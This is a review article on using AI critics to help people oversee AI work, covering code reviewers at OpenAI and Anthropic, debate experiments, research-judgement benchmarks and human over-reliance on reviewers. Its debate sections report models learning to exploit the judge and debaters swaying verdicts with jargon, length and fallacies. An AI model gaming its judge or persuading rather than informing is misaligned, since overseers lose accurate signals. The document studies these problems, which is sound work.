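Model critique helps people find errors they would otherwise miss, most clearly in code. It also raises false alarms that take time to check, and people who trust a critic too much may stop looking for errors themselves. Even the best models still judge poorly where there is no answer key and experts often disagree.

People supervise language models partly by judging their work, and this gets harder as the work gets longer and more specialised. A programmer, for example, may not have time to read every line of a large change. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that people can't fully check. Model critique could help because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. If a critic reports that a program crashes on an empty list, the programmer only has to run that one case to confirm it.

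### Early experiments on summaries and code

Two experiments at OpenAI introduced the use of model critiques to help people find errors. Their models were far weaker than current ones, so both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to describe flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that other people had deliberately written to mislead.

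Saunders and colleagues then compared how well a model could detect that a summary was flawed with how well it could describe the flaw. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. This is a problem for oversight, because a person can check a specific objection against the text but can do little with a probability that something is wrong.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a critic should find. CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, compared with about 25% for people paid to review the code. Inserted bugs may differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally, so the researchers also tested programs with natural errors. For these programs,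 raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and it reported more of them at settings that caught more real bugs. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting its false reports.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into its programming system Codex. They write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. A comment is worth showing if this value is positive:

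P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Write p for the probability that the comment is correct, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the condition

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a model's comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equal to another 5 lost minutes. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the comment is at least 23% likely to be correct. For a bug that would waste ten hours, 2.5% is enough. A correction that saves only 10 minutes is never worth reporting, even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues' example of a correction not worth reporting is a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

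Code-review models involve a trade-off between recall, the share of bugs the reviewer catches, and precision, the share of its comments that are correct. OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. When training code-writing models, it favors recall instead, since no one has to read the false alarms.

Earlier reviewers mostly saw only the changed lines and a little of the code around them. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole repository and run code. Further training for code review improved it again. Running code also gives the model outside feedback, so better judgement alone does not explain the improvement.

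At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that developers take the comments seriously, but it doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or accept a wrong one because Codex can make the change in seconds. The figure also doesn't count the bugs that the reviewer missed.

The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so it may overlook its own mistakes. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code.

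Another test measured how many known bugs the reviewer caught as its reasoning was reduced. With a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, it still caught a large share of the serious bugs, but recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Because the test used only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, it can't measure how many bugs every reviewer misses. That number is more worrying if the critic tends to miss the same errors the writer makes.

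Confirming a comment can also take longer than the argument for critique assumes. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) says that experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Several times, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right.

### How the Claude Code team reviews code

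Anthropic faces the same shortage of human attention. When it launched its own reviewer, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests got a skim instead of a careful reading. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) describe the process for Claude Code, a programming agent whose own code is now about 90% Claude's work:

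1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Once the author submits the change, automated tests run. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security.
3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no one, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always require a person.
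4. Anthropic's employees use the new version first. It then goes out to users gradually, and the team can quickly undo it.

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into the product more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of critique, because the process has many layers. Twice as many changes with a 40% lower revert rate would still mean 20% more reverts in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The revert rate also doesn't include bugs that nobody noticed.

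Critique can also go on too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to the developer blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026). The team also turns past incidents into tests for the reviewer, and keeps a change to its prompts, tools or model only if the test score rises.

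The same developer objects that every reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. He had other companies' models review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. paddo acknowledges that these numbers are rough. One pull request supplied 12 of the 29 reviews, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The logs also don't show how many of the bugs another Claude review would have caught. Still, Claude could discard the false findings before they did harm. The controlled experiment lacked this safeguard when GPT-5.5 rewrote Claude's programs.

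OpenAI and Anthropic are both describing their own products, and most of their figures measure review activity more directly than errors. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* reports that the share of changes at Anthropic that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer. This increase means that more bugs were found only if enough of the comments were correct.

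### Debate before a judge

A single critic may object to sound work, and a reader who can't check the objection hears no defense of the work. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a remedy: two models argue for opposing answers and attack each other's claims, and a judge decides which model is right.

The judge needs to examine only part of an argument. If one debater makes a long argument, the other can attack its weakest step, and the debate then continues on that step alone until the disagreement is small enough to settle. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could decide a much larger class of problems than by checking a single written proof (PSPACE rather than NP, in complexity theory). This result assumes perfect play, and using the method in practice requires a further assumption, that it is harder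 to lie than to refute a lie.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random, and 88.9% when two debaters picked the pixels.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Part of the gain came from debaters quoting the story, which gave judges information they would otherwise have lacked. According to a research review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), later work found that debate does not consistently beat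 a judge answering directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

The newest experiment on whether debate makes judges more accurate used questions about scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true.

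| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point gain for individual people is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Of 92 judges, 38 answered correctly before reading a debate and 53 afterwards, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The people who read a debate also started ten points below those who heard from a single adviser. Afterwards the two groups differed by nine points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. Debate apparently helped people abandon false beliefs, but many were still wrong afterwards.

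People's confidence after the debate helped predict whether they were right. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. Giving confident judges more weight also produced the best result in the table.

The results for models acting as judges were mixed. Gemma's loss was large and statistically significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's could be due to chance. This is a problem for plans to train models with automated debates, because the weaker judge would sometimes reward the wrong side. Carro and colleagues mention two experiments with this kind of training. In one, it made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. In the other, it reduced this kind of cheating compared with ordinary feedback from a model.

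Debaters can exploit human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, one side's arguments were longer or used jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind, while the evidence in the stories stayed the same. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

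The researchers had kept only manipulations that shifted the verdict of at least one of six models, so a typical rhetorical trick may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would select for similar tricks, because it rewards whatever persuades the judge.

### Judging research without an answer key

Code can be run and a detective story has a solution, but many decisions people would like help with, such as which research project to fund, have no such check. To test models on this kind of judgement, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident about and pairs whose scores differ by at least two points.

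In 60% of cases, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would do so in 77% of cases. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and most other models scored closer to chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so small differences in score between models mean little.

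The benchmark also has limits as a measure of good judgement. The labels record what experts preferred, and an unpopular proposal might have led to the better project. In a comment on *TASTE*, a LessWrong forum user objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it.

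Models do much better at research when they can use results to correct their mistakes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem. The model designs an experiment, reads the result and designs the next one, while a separate agent writes the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' score with less than half as much computation. Choosing experiments is a different task from comparing proposals, but the contrast with TASTE fits the evidence on outside feedback. Models in TASTE never learn whether they picked a poor proposal.

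### Trusting a clean review

When a reviewer reports no problems, people may take this as proof that there are none. Trębacz says OpenAI has begun to see developers rely on the reviewer in this way, although the number of bugs that slip through suggests it is not yet a large problem.

Trusting a model reviewer too much can reduce or even reverse its benefit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious bug, and a person who reads them carefully finds half. Without a model, 50 bugs get through. If a model catches 60 of the 100 and the person still reads everything with the same care, they find half of the remaining 40, and only 20 get through. If the person instead accepts every change the model doesn't flag, 40 get through, and most of the benefit is lost. If the model catches only 40 bugs, a person who trusts it this way lets 60 through, which is more than with no model at all.

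Shi, Christ and colleagues measured a similar loss in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short justification, or worked through a version of the task that Google's Gemini had split into parts and partly filled in. The researchers used the most common answer among three people as the final answer.

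| Help | Right when that model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet's help hardly changed people's overall accuracy, because gains on the questions it got right were offset by losses on the ones it got wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and its help raised people's accuracy on those by 7.3 points, which adds 4.8 points to the overall figure. On the other 34.7%, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, which subtracts 5.6. People with Sonnet's help therefore caught far fewer of its errors, and catching those errors is the purpose of oversight. They also recognised 81.2% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 89.7% for people working alone.

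The people in this study saw suggested answers rather than critiques, and a list of possible faults might make people more suspicious instead of less. The researchers also treat the comparison as observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. They tried to limit deference by showing Sonnet's answers in random order and hiding its confidence. But on one test of deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

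Critiques can also draw people's attention to the same few points. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, but the peer-review panels of models also moved closer to agreement after reading one another's reviews, and they did not become more accurate. The model in the trial found no faults in its own critique and rated it 8.

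As a precaution, people can record their own judgement before they see the critique, at least on a sample of the work. A team could also insert known bugs into some changes, as the CriticGPT researchers did, and count how many both the model reviewer and the person miss. Comparing that number with how many the same people miss without the model would show whether they have stopped looking for bugs themselves.
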